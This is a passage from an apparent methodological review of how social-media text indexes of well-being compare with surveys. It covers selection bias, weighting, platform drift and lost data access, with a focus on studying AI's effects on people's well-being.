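They also found that their scores correlated more strongly than Gallup's survey answers with county statistics such as income, unemployment and suicide rates, and they take this as evidence that their scores are more valid. The class differences in wording that Jaidka and colleagues found weaken this evidence, because a word list could correlate with a county's income partly by picking up differences in how richer and poorer people write.

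### Agreement between places and agreement over time

A text index can rank places correctly and still get the direction of every change wrong. Suppose that between 2022 and 2026, one town's survey score rises from 5.0 to 5.3 and another's falls from 7.0 to 6.8. Over the same period, the index moves from 5.0 to 4.8 for the first town and from 7.0 to 7.2 for the second. It ranks the towns correctly in both years, but shows the first town's score falling and the second's rising, the opposite of the survey.

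To study whether people's well-being changed as they took up AI, researchers need text scores that agree with surveys on change over time. In particular, the scores need to capture how that change differs between people who use AI a lot and people who don't. Iacus and colleagues couldn't test this because at least 18 of the 30 countries in their World Values Survey comparison appear in only one year. They also point out that their country-year models mix change over time with differences between countries.

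*A year of pandemic* compared surveys with a happiness index based on tweets from ten countries in 2020. The index ranked countries much as Eurobarometer's life satisfaction question and the World Happiness Report did. But its correlation with survey well-being over time was uncertain in the four European countries where this could be checked, although it tracked consumer confidence relatively well.

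Text scores agree better with surveys on short-term mood. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, asked readers of an Austrian newspaper's website how they felt on each of 20 days in November 2020, and collected 268,128 answers. The daily share of positive answers correlated 0.93 with the tone of posts in the newspaper's own forum. Day-to-day changes in tone accounted for 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes in mood. The tone of tweets by Austrians, who mostly hadn't taken the survey, correlated 0.63 with the survey answers. That rose to 0.90 when the researchers included accounts with more followers and assumed that Twitter lagged by a day, but they made both adjustments after seeing the data.

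In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021) covered two years rather than twenty days, comparing 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people. They gave men and women equal weight because men had written 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known. They also registered their predictions in advance and tested them on months that hadn't happened yet, so they couldn't adjust the method to fit the later data.

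| Survey answer | Scoring method | Correlation up to October 2020 | Correlation after that, to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Trained model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Trained model | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Trained model | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Twitter scores continued to agree well with the survey on sadness, but not on fear. Fear jumped in both the survey and the tweets when the pandemic reached Britain, and one jump that large can produce a high correlation by itself. The agreement weakened once fear was changing less. The word list failed to track happiness, as did similar lists in Jaidka's study of counties.

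Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, followed the same 21,576 British Twitter users for 35 weeks, which limited changes in who was posting. They tuned a copy of the language model Llama 3 on each week's tweets and then asked each copy YouGov's mood question. The answers correlated strongly with the real survey results for some emotions but not all, even though the tuning used no survey data.

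Text can therefore track daily or weekly changes in a population's mood, at least during a pandemic, when mood changes a lot. Any effect of AI is likely to be smaller and to build up over years. Suppose an index tracks weekly swings of half a point perfectly but also drifts upwards by 0.1 points a year for reasons unrelated to well-being. In a 20-week test, the drift adds less than 0.04 points, and the index correlates almost perfectly with a survey. After three years, the index is 0.3 points too high, an error that could easily hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

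A correlation also doesn't measure the size of movements. If the survey average falls by one point and the text index by a fifth of a point, the two can still correlate perfectly. To estimate how much AI changed well-being, researchers also need to know how many survey points a movement in the index corresponds to, and that number could change.

### The expression gap

Even a scorer that interpreted every post correctly would not reduce the expression gap, which comes partly from when people post. Suppose 70% of people's days are good, and they post on 10% of good days but only 5% of bad ones. Then 82% of posts describe good days. If people start posting on bad days as often as on good ones, the figure falls to 70%, although their lives haven't changed. If they start telling a chatbot about half of the bad days they would have posted about, instead of posting, it rises to 90%.

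Carpi, Hino and colleagues (2020), in *On a Japanese Subjective Well-Being Indicator Based on Twitter data*, warn that people's wish to present themselves in a certain way to an audience can distort what they post. They also think posts are better for measuring short-term mood than for measuring people's considered judgements of their lives, which fits the results above.

Mangalik and colleagues reply that self-presentation need not matter. Their method treats writing as behaviour and learns which words go with depression, whatever the writer's motive, so it doesn't have to assume that cheerful words come from cheerful people. If depressed people boast about their holidays, a model can learn to treat boasting as a sign of depression. Some of the evidence supports this. In the Facebook study by Bonner and colleagues, self-reported happiness correlated only weakly with the use of positive emotion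 words (0.11), slightly more with words such as "we" and "us" (0.14), and most strongly with negative emotion words (−0.23).

A model that predicts survey answers from text stays accurate only while the link between the two stays the same. *Sharing feelings online* found that the link between emotional language on Facebook and people's own reports of distress was generally stronger for young adults than for older ones. If a platform's users grow older, the same words become weaker evidence of distress, and a model trained on the earlier users will misjudge the later ones. The spread of AI could have a similar effect if it changes what people choose to say in public.

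People also often write about someone else's feelings. Garcia and colleagues found that British tweets containing sad words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person, and tweets with fearful words were 62% more likely. They think tweets may have tracked the mood of the whole country, even though Twitter users are an unusual group, partly because users were describing the people around them. But this could mislead studies of AI, since a post about strangers losing their jobs to AI would raise a worry index even if its author was calm and the strangers were fine.

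Some cultures expect more restraint in expressing emotion, so a country's lower score may reflect its conventions rather than a lower quality of life. Carpi and colleagues built matching indexes for Italy and Japan partly to separate the two. These conventions mainly affect comparisons between countries, but they could also distort trends within a country if they are changing.

### Public mood as a subject of its own

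Some researchers don't think a text index should be judged by how well it reproduces a survey. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) argues that asking people about their well-being biases the answers, so it is better to listen to what they say unprompted. Its main evidence comes from the economist Angus Deaton, who studied Gallup's daily survey of Americans during the financial crisis that began in 2008. Asking about politics just before the question about people's lives changed the answers by far more than the crisis did at its worst.

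Researchers who built an index from 143 million Italian tweets describe it as a measure of the sentiment society expresses rather than a sum of individuals' well-being. Iacus and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They treat tweets and surveys as related, complementary sources, and say that near-perfect agreement would have been surprising.

The mood of public conversation affects the people who read it, including those who never post, and surveys of private feelings don't measure it. If AI made online discussion angrier, that would be worth knowing even if life satisfaction stayed the same.

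But most decisions about AI depend on how people are actually doing. A government considering limits on companion chatbots for teenagers needs to know whether the teenagers are lonelier, which it can't learn from gloomier posts about chatbots. Treating an index as a measure of public mood also makes it very hard to prove wrong, since any disagreement with a survey can be attributed to public mood. Between 2014 and 2015, the Italian index's score for quality of working life rose from 15 to 39 out of 100, while its score for trust and belonging fell from 63 to 40. Italians' working lives are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Without an outside measure, nobody can tell whether public conversation changed that much or the method produced the shifts.

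Surveys are an imperfect check for reasons besides question order. Ahnert and colleagues note that people recall past feelings inaccurately and that knowing they are being observed can change what they feel, so surveys don't measure felt emotion directly either. People may also under-report depression because of stigma. AI-written answers are now also a problem for online surveys.

These errors limit how much agreement to expect. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* describes a study of 229 working women whose answers about their life satisfaction, given two weeks apart, correlated only 0.50 to 0.70. If the reliability of a survey answer is 0.6, even a perfect text score could correlate with the answer at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77. Bonner and colleagues found correlations below 0.30 for individuals, far under that limit, so unreliable answers can explain only a small part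 of the shortfall.

Averaging over thousands of respondents removes much of this noise, but surveys still don't agree perfectly with one another. Garcia and colleagues found that parallel weekly polls before the 2020 US presidential election correlated at 0.66 on support for Joe Biden and 0.53 on support for Donald Trump. Their tweet-based index correlated about as strongly with YouGov's survey. This is a fair defence of the index, though support for the candidates may have changed so little from week to week that much of the variation in the polls was sampling noise.

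## Who writes, and whom the text leaves out

A polling organisation chooses whom to ask, but someone building a text index has to take whoever writes. The index includes only people who have an account, post often enough, let strangers read their posts and say something about how they feel. Each of these conditions can over-represent happy or unhappy people.

### From having an account to writing about feelings

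Pew Research Center asked 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 which platforms they ever use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults that covered chatbots. The table gives the percentage of each group that uses X, Reddit or an AI chatbot. The figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only.

| Group | X | Reddit | AI chatbots |
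|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 25 | 49 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 40 | 66 |
| Ages 30–49 | 20 | 35 | 61 |
| Ages 50–64 | 17 | 18 | 42 |
| Ages 65 and over | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Men | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Women | 14 | 23 | 47 |
| White | 16 | 25 | 46 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Black | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| Asian | 27 | 43 | 70 |

Older people are nearly absent from X and Reddit. People with less schooling are also underrepresented on Reddit, which 12% of adults with a high school education or less use, compared with 36% of college graduates. Chatbot users are closer to the population in gender but not in income, since 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults.

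Estimates of chatbot use also vary between surveys. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, but in February only 49% had told Pew that they ever use a chatbot. Growth can't explain much of this gap, because weekly use in Rainie and Anderson's own surveys took over a year to rise from 52% to 65%. The two surveys probably count different products or reach different people, so a study that compares users with non-users could classify many people differently depending on which survey's approach it follows.

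Having an account also doesn't mean posting regularly. In 2025, 21% of US adults used X but only 10% used it daily (Gottfried and Park, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). Daily users were more skewed toward men than users overall, with 15% of men and 6% of women using X daily. Many daily users may only read. Researchers then exclude people who write too little to score.

Researchers also lack access to most text. Facebook reaches 70% of American adults, far more than X, but researchers usually need volunteers to share their Facebook posts, and volunteers are another selected group. To build an index of places from X, researchers need to know where users live. Iacus and colleagues describe people who attach a location to their tweets as a small and socially distinctive subset of the population, whose make-up may vary by country. Software that keeps only English posts can also wrongly discard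 posts in African American English.

The last filter is what people choose to write about. Iacus and colleagues say their index measures how inclined people are to express well-being online, rather than how common well-being is. Suppose 10 of a town's 100 users are depressed. Eight of them each post one tweet about it, and 10 of the other 90 each post one saying they feel fine. Then 8 of the 18 relevant tweets, or 44%, express depression, although only 10% of the users are depressed.

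Small biases at each step multiply. If contented people are 10% more likely than others to pass each of five filters, they are 61% more likely to pass all five. In a population that is half contented, they would make up 62% of the people in the index. Biases can also cancel out, for instance if contented people post more often but unhappy people write more about their feelings.

### How a tiny correlation spoils a huge sample

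In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) worked out exactly how much error selection causes. He gives each person in the population a value R, which is 1 if the collection includes that person and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y be the person's well-being, and let f be the fraction of the population in the collection, which is also the average of R.

Multiply R by Y for each person and average the results over the whole population. People who didn't write contribute zero, so the answer is f times the writers' average well-being. If writing had nothing to do with well-being, the answer would be f times the population's average. The difference between these two quantities is the covariance of R and Y, and dividing it by f gives the error in the writers' average. A covariance is the correlation of two variables times both of their standard deviations, and the standard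 deviation of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is √(f(1 − f)). Putting that in and simplifying gives

writers' average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the collection and well-being, and σ is the standard deviation of well-being. For example, four people score 4, 6, 6 and 8, and only one of the sixes and the eight write. The writers average 7 and the population averages 6. Here f is 0.5, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 1.41, and their product in the formula is 1, which is the error.

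The identity holds regardless of how people came to write. It requires Y to be correct for everyone observed, so it covers selection but not scoring error, machine text or the expression gap. Its three factors measure data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The error falls in proportion to ρ but only slowly as f grows.

Now suppose 2.5 million of a country's 250 million adults write posts. One adult in a hundred is in the collection, so √((1 − f)/f) is √99, or about 10. Suppose also that ρ is 0.005 and that well-being, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a standard deviation of 2. The error is 0.005 × 10 × 2, or 0.1 points. A simple random sample of n people typically misses by about 2 ÷ √n, and this equals 0.1 when n is 400. The 2.5 million writers are therefore worth about as much as 400 people chosen at random. More generally, the effective sample size is approximately

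f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

A correlation of 0.005 is very small. In this example, it would arise if one extra point of well-being raised a person's chance of writing from 1% to 1.025%. Meng took the figure from a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and answering the survey was about -0.005. The correlation between well-being and posting could be larger or smaller. Researchers can't calculate it from the posts alone, because the posts come only from people who write. They also need an outside figure for the population's true average well-being, just as the election result gave the true vote share.

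Treating the 2.5 million writers as a random sample would give a margin of error of about 0.0025 points, but the actual error is forty times as large. More posts would narrow the margin without moving the estimate much closer to the truth, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

The false confidence also grows with the population. Measured in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, the error is ρ × √N, where N is the number of people in the population. That is 79 standard errors in the country of 250 million adults. In a country of 300,000 adults where 1% of people write, the same correlation still gives an error of 0.1 points, but this is only 2.7 standard errors, because a random sample of 3,000 people has a larger standard error. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a poll before the 2024 US election. The poll's estimates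 for Trump were more than ten standard errors off in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, and within the normal range in Vermont and Wyoming.

This error matters for research on AI because the effects being studied are also small. If the correlation ρ is 0.005 and the fraction f of adults observed is 1%, the error is 0.05 standard deviations. The population average would move by the same amount if half of all adults used chatbots and each became lonelier by the amount found in the deactivation experiment. The error can also vary from year to year, because ρ and f can change whenever a platform's users do.

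### A survey of 250,000 people that did worse than one of 1,000

Health authorities count vaccinations, so survey estimates of vaccine uptake can be checked against the official count. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook invited a new sample of its users every day to answer a survey run with two universities, and about 250,000 people answered each week. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared its results with the official count in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). They found that by May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week was 14 points too high.

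The poll by the news site Axios and the pollster Ipsos had only about 1,000 respondents per wave. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Ipsos recruited them by drawing postal addresses at random, and gave a tablet and an internet connection to people who had neither. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding* puts the poll's overestimate at 5 points, more than the roughly 3 points that sampling noise alone would usually cause in a poll of this size. The error was still less than a third as large as Facebook's, even though the sample was 250 times smaller.

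*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that selection can distort the level of an estimate but objects that Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. It also argues that the Facebook survey is worth thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for deciding which areas need resources. This is a fair point for text indexes too if their slant is constant, but that is hard to establish without a benchmark.

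The survey benchmark can also be wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. The difference was statistically significant in 29 surveys, 24 of which overestimated the rate. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. People who answer surveys are apparently more likely than others to get vaccinated, and they may also differ in well-being.

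### Weighting people to match the census

The usual remedy is post-stratification, or weighting by group, which Jaidka and colleagues also used. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and each age group uses X at the national rate. The average scores in the last column are invented.

| Age | Adults | X users | Share of adults | Share of users | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 2,000 | 620 | 20% | 32.9% | 0.61 | 5 |
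| 30–49 | 3,500 | 700 | 35% | 37.1% | 0.94 | 6 |
| 50–64 | 2,500 | 425 | 25% | 22.5% | 1.11 | 6 |
| 65 and over | 2,000 | 140 | 20% | 7.4% | 2.69 | 7 |

The researcher weights each user's score by their age group's share of adults in the census divided by that group's share of users in the data. Weighting raises the average for the 1,885 users from 5.7 to 6.0, because older users, who are more contented, count for more. The weighted average is the one the town would have if X users in each age group were typical of that group.

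Weighting makes an average less stable, because one user over 65 counts as much as four users under 30. Leslie Kish's formula, the usual measure of this loss, gives an effective sample size of about 1,490 here. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that Kish's figure ignores any selection that remains after weighting. If a correlation of 0.05 remained between using X and well-being, Meng's formula would give an effective sample size of about 90.

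Weighting by several traits at once is harder because census tables often give only separate totals for age, gender, income and education, not the number of young, low-income women with degrees in each county. Researchers can multiply the separate shares as if the traits were unrelated. They can also use raking, which adjusts the weights until the ages match the census, then until the incomes match, and so on, repeating the cycle until all the traits match closely enough.

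### Guessing people's age and income from their words

X (formerly Twitter) doesn't provide researchers with its users' age or income, so they infer these from users' language. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested how well this works for 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties.

The age and gender models add up weighted words, using weights that other researchers had learned from people who gave their age and gender on Facebook, Twitter or blogs. Age estimates correlated 0.86 with people's stated ages, and the gender model was right 90% of the time. The income model learned from 2,623 people who reported their income and shared their posts, but its estimates correlated only 0.41 with actual income. The education model sorted people into three levels and was right 62% of the time.

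Models that estimate users' age and income pull uncertain guesses toward the average of the people they learned from. The model estimated that the median Twitter user in a typical county was 22 years old, while national surveys of Twitter users suggested 29. The error was larger for income. The model put the median user at about $36,000, below the census figure of $48,000, but the surveys suggested about $59,000. Weighting by the model's raw guesses would therefore have treated Twitter users as poorer than their neighbours when they were probably richer.

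Giorgi and colleagues then used the weighted language of each county's users to predict the county's life satisfaction, deaths from heart disease, suicides, and share of adults in poor or fair health. If weighting made the users more representative, the predictions should have improved. The table shows how closely the predictions matched official or survey figures in counties the model had not been trained on.

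| Weighting | Life satisfaction | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.640 |
| Age, standard method | 0.239 | 0.487 |
| Income, standard method | 0.455 | 0.599 |
| Education, standard method | 0.457 | 0.648 |
| Income, improved method | 0.542 | 0.677 |

Standard weighting by age made the estimates much less accurate, as did weighting by every combination of traits tested. This was partly because the guesses about users' traits were poor, and partly because some groups contained very few people. A county might have only 100 users in the data, and a single user over 65 could represent a fifth of its adults.

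The improved method spreads out the guessed traits so that their national distribution matches surveys of Twitter users. It merges neighbouring bands, such as two ranges of income, until each contains at least 50 users. It also adds ten imaginary users to each county, with the same mix of traits as the county's residents. For example, if a county has 100 users and only one is over 65, but 20% of its residents are, the ordinary weight for that group is 20. Adding ten imaginary users, two of them over 65, brings the group to 3 of 110 users and lowers its weight to about 7.

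With these changes, weighting by income let the model explain 29% of the variation in life satisfaction, up from 19%. Part of the gain may be luck, since the researchers chose the settings that worked best in these same counties. An earlier study by Aron Culotta found that weighting by gender and race improved 20 of 27 health predictions, but it covered only the 100 most populous counties.

### When people write because of how they feel

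Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who write feel the same on average as the people who don't. Suppose half of every age group rates life at 8 and half at 4, so every group's true average is 6. If the unhappy half is twice as likely to write, the writers in every group average 5.3. Weighting the groups still gives 5.3, because the average is the same in every group.

Weighting users to match the population's age mix can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose young and old people each make up half of a town, and both groups have a true average well-being of 6. Young people post regardless of mood and make up 90% of users. The few older users are mostly there because they are lonely, and they average 4. The unweighted average is 5.8. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers it to 5.0, because it gives more influence to the older users, who are the least typical of their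 age group.

Weighting wasn't enough to correct the Facebook vaccination survey. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023) describes how the survey's producers weighted the answers by age and gender to account for users who hadn't responded, then adjusted for adults who weren't on Facebook. The estimated vaccination rate was still 17 points too high, presumably because vaccinated people were more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age and gender.

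A researcher could remove this kind of selection by weighting on well-being itself, but that requires knowing how well-being is distributed in the population, which is what the index is supposed to estimate. Weighting on more detailed traits helps if those traits are related to both how people feel and whether they write. Marital status, employment and living alone might correct more of the bias than gender does, but they are harder to guess from someone's posts.

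### Selection into using AI

People's state of mind may affect whether they use AI. A lonely person has more reason to talk to a chatbot than someone with a partner at home. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults, and one in five under 30, use chatbots for emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had done so.

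These figures show that distressed users use AI differently from other users, but not that distress leads people to start using it. Testing that would require measuring people's well-being before they started. But even a tendency that isn't strong could mislead. Suppose 20% of adults are lonely, and 70% of lonely adults use chatbots compared with 44% of everyone else. Then 49% of all adults use chatbots, the same share as in Pew's survey, and 28% of users are lonely compared with 12% of non-users. Loneliness would be more than twice as common among users even if AI had no effect on anyone.

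Six in ten people who don't use chatbots say lack of interest is a major reason, and 40% say they are not at all likely to use one in the next year. Non-users are also much older than users. These differences make them a poor guide to how users would feel without AI, so researchers have to look for non-users who otherwise resemble users.

The mix of people who use AI is also changing. In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots, and by 2026 the gap had closed. If women and men differ in how much distress they express, the average distress expressed by AI users would change as women joined, even if no individual felt any different.

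AI may also change who keeps writing in public. Suppose a forum index includes only people who post at least three times a week. It covers 300 people who average 5 out of 10 and 700 who average 7, so its overall average is 6.4. The unhappier 300 take up chatbots, and half of them drop below three posts a week because they talk to the chatbot instead. The index rises to about 6.65 although nobody feels better. Their conversations with the chatbot would show how they feel, but researchers see those only when users agree to share them.

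These two kinds of selection can bias results in opposite directions. If unhappy people are more likely to take up AI, comparing users with non-users makes AI look more harmful than it is. If the same people then post less in public, an index of public posts makes the population look happier than it is. Lowering the threshold to one post a week would keep more of the 150 missing people in the forum index, but some of their scores would be based on very little text.

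## Changes in platforms and in access to data

A collection of posts that leaves some people out can still track change accurately if it leaves out the same kinds of people every year and nothing else about the platform changes. Platforms rarely stay the same for long, because users come and go, owners redesign them, and people start using words differently. Since 2023, several companies have also ended researchers' access to posts.

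Google Flu Trends went wrong partly because its platform changed. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues found that its flu estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Alarming news about flu explains some of the error, but Google had also changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting further search terms, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". Both changes probably led people who didn't have flu to search for it more.

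### Who is on the platform

A well-being index can fall even if nobody feels worse, because the mix of users on a platform can change. Suppose a platform has two groups of users, one averaging 6.5 out of 10 and the other 5.5. If the happier group's share of users falls from 60% to 40%, the overall average falls from 6.1 to 5.9, even though neither group's average has changed.

before: 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 6.1

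after: 0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 5.9

The drop of 0.2 is the change in the happier group's share (−0.2) times the difference between the groups (1 point). If everyone had also become 0.1 points happier, the index would still have fallen, from 6.1 to 6.0. Researchers can remove this error by holding the shares fixed, but only if they can tell which group each user belongs to. That is feasible for age groups but much harder for groups such as people with and without close friends.

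Platforms can lose users quickly enough to change their users' average happiness. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who use X fell from 21% in 2025 to 18% in the first half of 2026, a loss of about one user in seven. If the people who left were on average a point happier than those who stayed, and nobody joined, their departure would have lowered the average by about 0.14 points.

New users may also behave differently from old ones. Wolf, Lorenz-Spreen and Lehmann (2021), in *Successive cohorts of Twitter users show increasing activity and shrinking content horizons*, studied 600,000 Twitter users between 2012 and 2019. People who joined in the same period behaved fairly consistently over the years, but each new wave was more active than the last, with newer users tweeting more, retweeting each other more and moving between topics faster.

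Differences in how often people post affect any index that averages over posts. If old and new users are equally numerous but the old ones write 10 posts a month and the new ones 15, the new users have 60% of the influence. Averaging by person removes this imbalance, but requiring a minimum number of posts can still change who is included, because more people pass a threshold of three posts a week when everyone posts more. *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter* (2026) examined 13 numerical features of Twitter accounts, along with rules that select users by such thresholds, and found that the features varied from one quarter to the next. It didn't separate changes in who was observed from changes in the same people's behaviour, which need different corrections.

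### Changes to the product

Sen and colleagues distinguish system drift, which comes from changes to a platform, from behavioural drift, which comes from changes in how people use it. System drift can cause behavioural drift. For example, a list of trending topics can shift what people pay attention to and therefore what they write about.

Longer posts can raise some measures of sadness even if sad words are no more common overall. In November 2017, Twitter doubled its limit for most languages from 140 to 280 characters. If one word in a hundred is sad, a 15-word post has a 14% chance of containing at least one sad word, and a 20-word post has an 18% chance. An index based on the share of posts with a sad word would therefore rise as posts got longer, while one based on the percentage of words would not. The effect of Twitter's change was probably small, since Twitter said that only 5% of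 tweets in its trial went over 140 characters.

Some changes affect which posts researchers can use. In June 2019, Twitter stopped letting people attach exact coordinates to ordinary tweets, though they could still name a place. Indexes for towns and counties depend on location tags. If the people who had shared their coordinates differed from those who named a place, the change altered the sample.

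Feed ranking can change the tone of what people write. Facebook tested this in January 2012 on 689,003 users by hiding some of the emotional posts in their feeds for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, as counted by LIWC, and slightly more negative words. The effect was only 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the size of the loneliness effect in the deactivation experiment. A permanent change to everyone's feed could have a larger effect, because each person's posts also appear in other people's feeds. The users may have felt worse or merely matched the tone around them. Only matching the tone would be drift, but the index would change in the same way either way.

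Moderation changes both who writes and what they are willing to write. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in 2017 that after Reddit banned two hateful communities in 2015, more of those communities' members than expected left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. An index of anger on Reddit would have fallen, but that wouldn't show that these people had become less angry.

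Researchers who collect old posts also miss everyone who has since closed their account or been banned. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) notes that Twitter removed all public data from such accounts. Suppose a tenth of the users in 2020 later closed their accounts, and they had been a point less happy than the rest. A baseline for 2020 built today would be 0.1 points too high, and comparing it with newly collected posts would make well-being seem to fall even if it had not changed. One of the main attractions of text is that researchers can use it to build a baseline for the years before ChatGPT, and missing accounts make that baseline less reliable.

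The same platform redesign can cause both measurement drift and real psychological change. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a settlement in which Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to set default limits on how long and how late American teenagers use its platforms. If teenagers' late-night posts are gloomier than their daytime ones, an index of their posts will improve as the late-night ones disappear. The teenagers may also sleep better and feel happier, but the index can't separate that change from the effect of losing the late-night posts.

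### Moving to another platform

People sometimes leave a platform in groups. Sen and colleagues mention that Gab and Parler, two sites popular with the American far right, could draw groups of users away from mainstream platforms. An index of anger based on posts from the platform they left might then fall even if the country stayed as angry as before.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 prompted many users to move to Mastodon, a similar service that runs on many independent servers. Mastodon reported that its monthly users rose from about 300,000 to 2.5 million between October and November. Twitter had more than 200 million daily users at the time, so even if all the newcomers had left Twitter, the average happiness of its users could hardly have changed. If 1% of users leave and they are one point happier than the rest, the average falls by 0.01 points. The effect could be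 much larger in groups where a larger share of users left.

People who open an account on a new platform may keep using the old one. *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (2023) followed people's activity on both sites for the first ten weeks after the takeover and linked their behavior to whether they stayed. Someone who writes on both sites remains in an index built from Twitter posts but contributes fewer posts, perhaps on different subjects. Researchers who only count accounts wouldn't notice the change.

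### Changes in what words mean

During the pandemic, "positive" often referred to a test result. A word list that treats "positive" as a happy word would have counted "tested positive" as an expression of happiness. If one post in a hundred contained the phrase and posts averaged 15 words, it would have raised the measured share of positive words by 0.07 percentage points, about two-thirds of the change in Facebook's experiment. The spread of AI creates similar problems. "Hallucinating" used to suggest drugs or illness, and people now use it to describe chatbots that make things up.

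Language models can usually use context to tell a word's different meanings apart. In *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that their model, a version of Llama 3.2, can handle new slang without retraining, both from 2013 to 2023 and in later years. Their evidence is thin. The model reached an accuracy of 0.85 on a held-out fifth of the labelled tweets, but this figure covers all years together, so accuracy could have fallen over time, for example from 0.90 in 2015 to 0.80 in 2023. The claim about later years is weaker still, because Llama 3.2 was trained on text written before 2024.

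### The loss of research access

Until 2023, Twitter was unusually open. Academics could search tweets back to 2006, and *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that anyone could collect up to two million recent tweets a month for free. In February 2023, the company introduced paid tiers, in which $200 a month bought 15,000 tweets. At that rate, the 2.6 billion American tweets in the Human Flourishing Geographic Index would cost about $35 million and take more than 14,000 years to collect. The weekly county scores of Mangalik and colleagues needed at least 200 people per county posting three times a week, so 15,000 tweets a month would cover fewer than six counties.

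According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete the data they already had, and research on the platform now relies on old datasets.

Researchers studying Reddit had mostly used Pushshift, an independent archive of nearly all the site's public posts and comments. In May 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's access, and the archive later reopened only to the site's moderators. In July Reddit began charging heavy users of its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had said in April that the company shouldn't give valuable data to the largest companies for free, and AI developers were among those he meant. The demand for training data therefore helped close one of the best sources for studying AI's effects. In June, thousands of Reddit communities shut temporarily to protest the charges. Their closure would cause a dip in any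 index built from forum posts, even if nothing had changed in people's lives.

Access to the main platforms has changed as follows.

| Platform | End of 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter) | Free to academics, back to 2006 | Paid, except for some research under EU law |
| Reddit | Pushshift archive | Pushshift for moderators only |
| Facebook and Instagram | CrowdTangle, which Meta closed in 2024 | Meta Content Library, by application |
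| TikTok | No research service | Research service, by application |
| Bluesky | Not yet open to the public | Open to anyone |

The details for X, TikTok and Bluesky in 2026 come from *Beyond Disinformation* (2026). After a year's work on access to social media data, an expert taskforce in Britain concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, including in work on children's well-being (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

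### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study "systemic risks" a legal right to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These risks include harm to users' mental well-being. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers apply directly to the platform for public posts. For data that is not public, a national regulator must vet the researchers and then request the data on their behalf.

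The route for researchers to request public data has existed since 2023 but works badly. *Puppets or partners? (2026)* cites evaluations in which platforms delayed or refused requests. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers adequate access, and preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rules.

Researchers who get access may still receive incomplete data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to controlled accounts during two election campaigns, then looked for the same posts through the platforms' research services. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to 83% of the accompanying information. For one Instagram post, researchers could retrieve 100 of the 236 pieces of data that the user's browser received. The accounts mostly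 interacted with political content, so the losses may differ for posts about everyday life.

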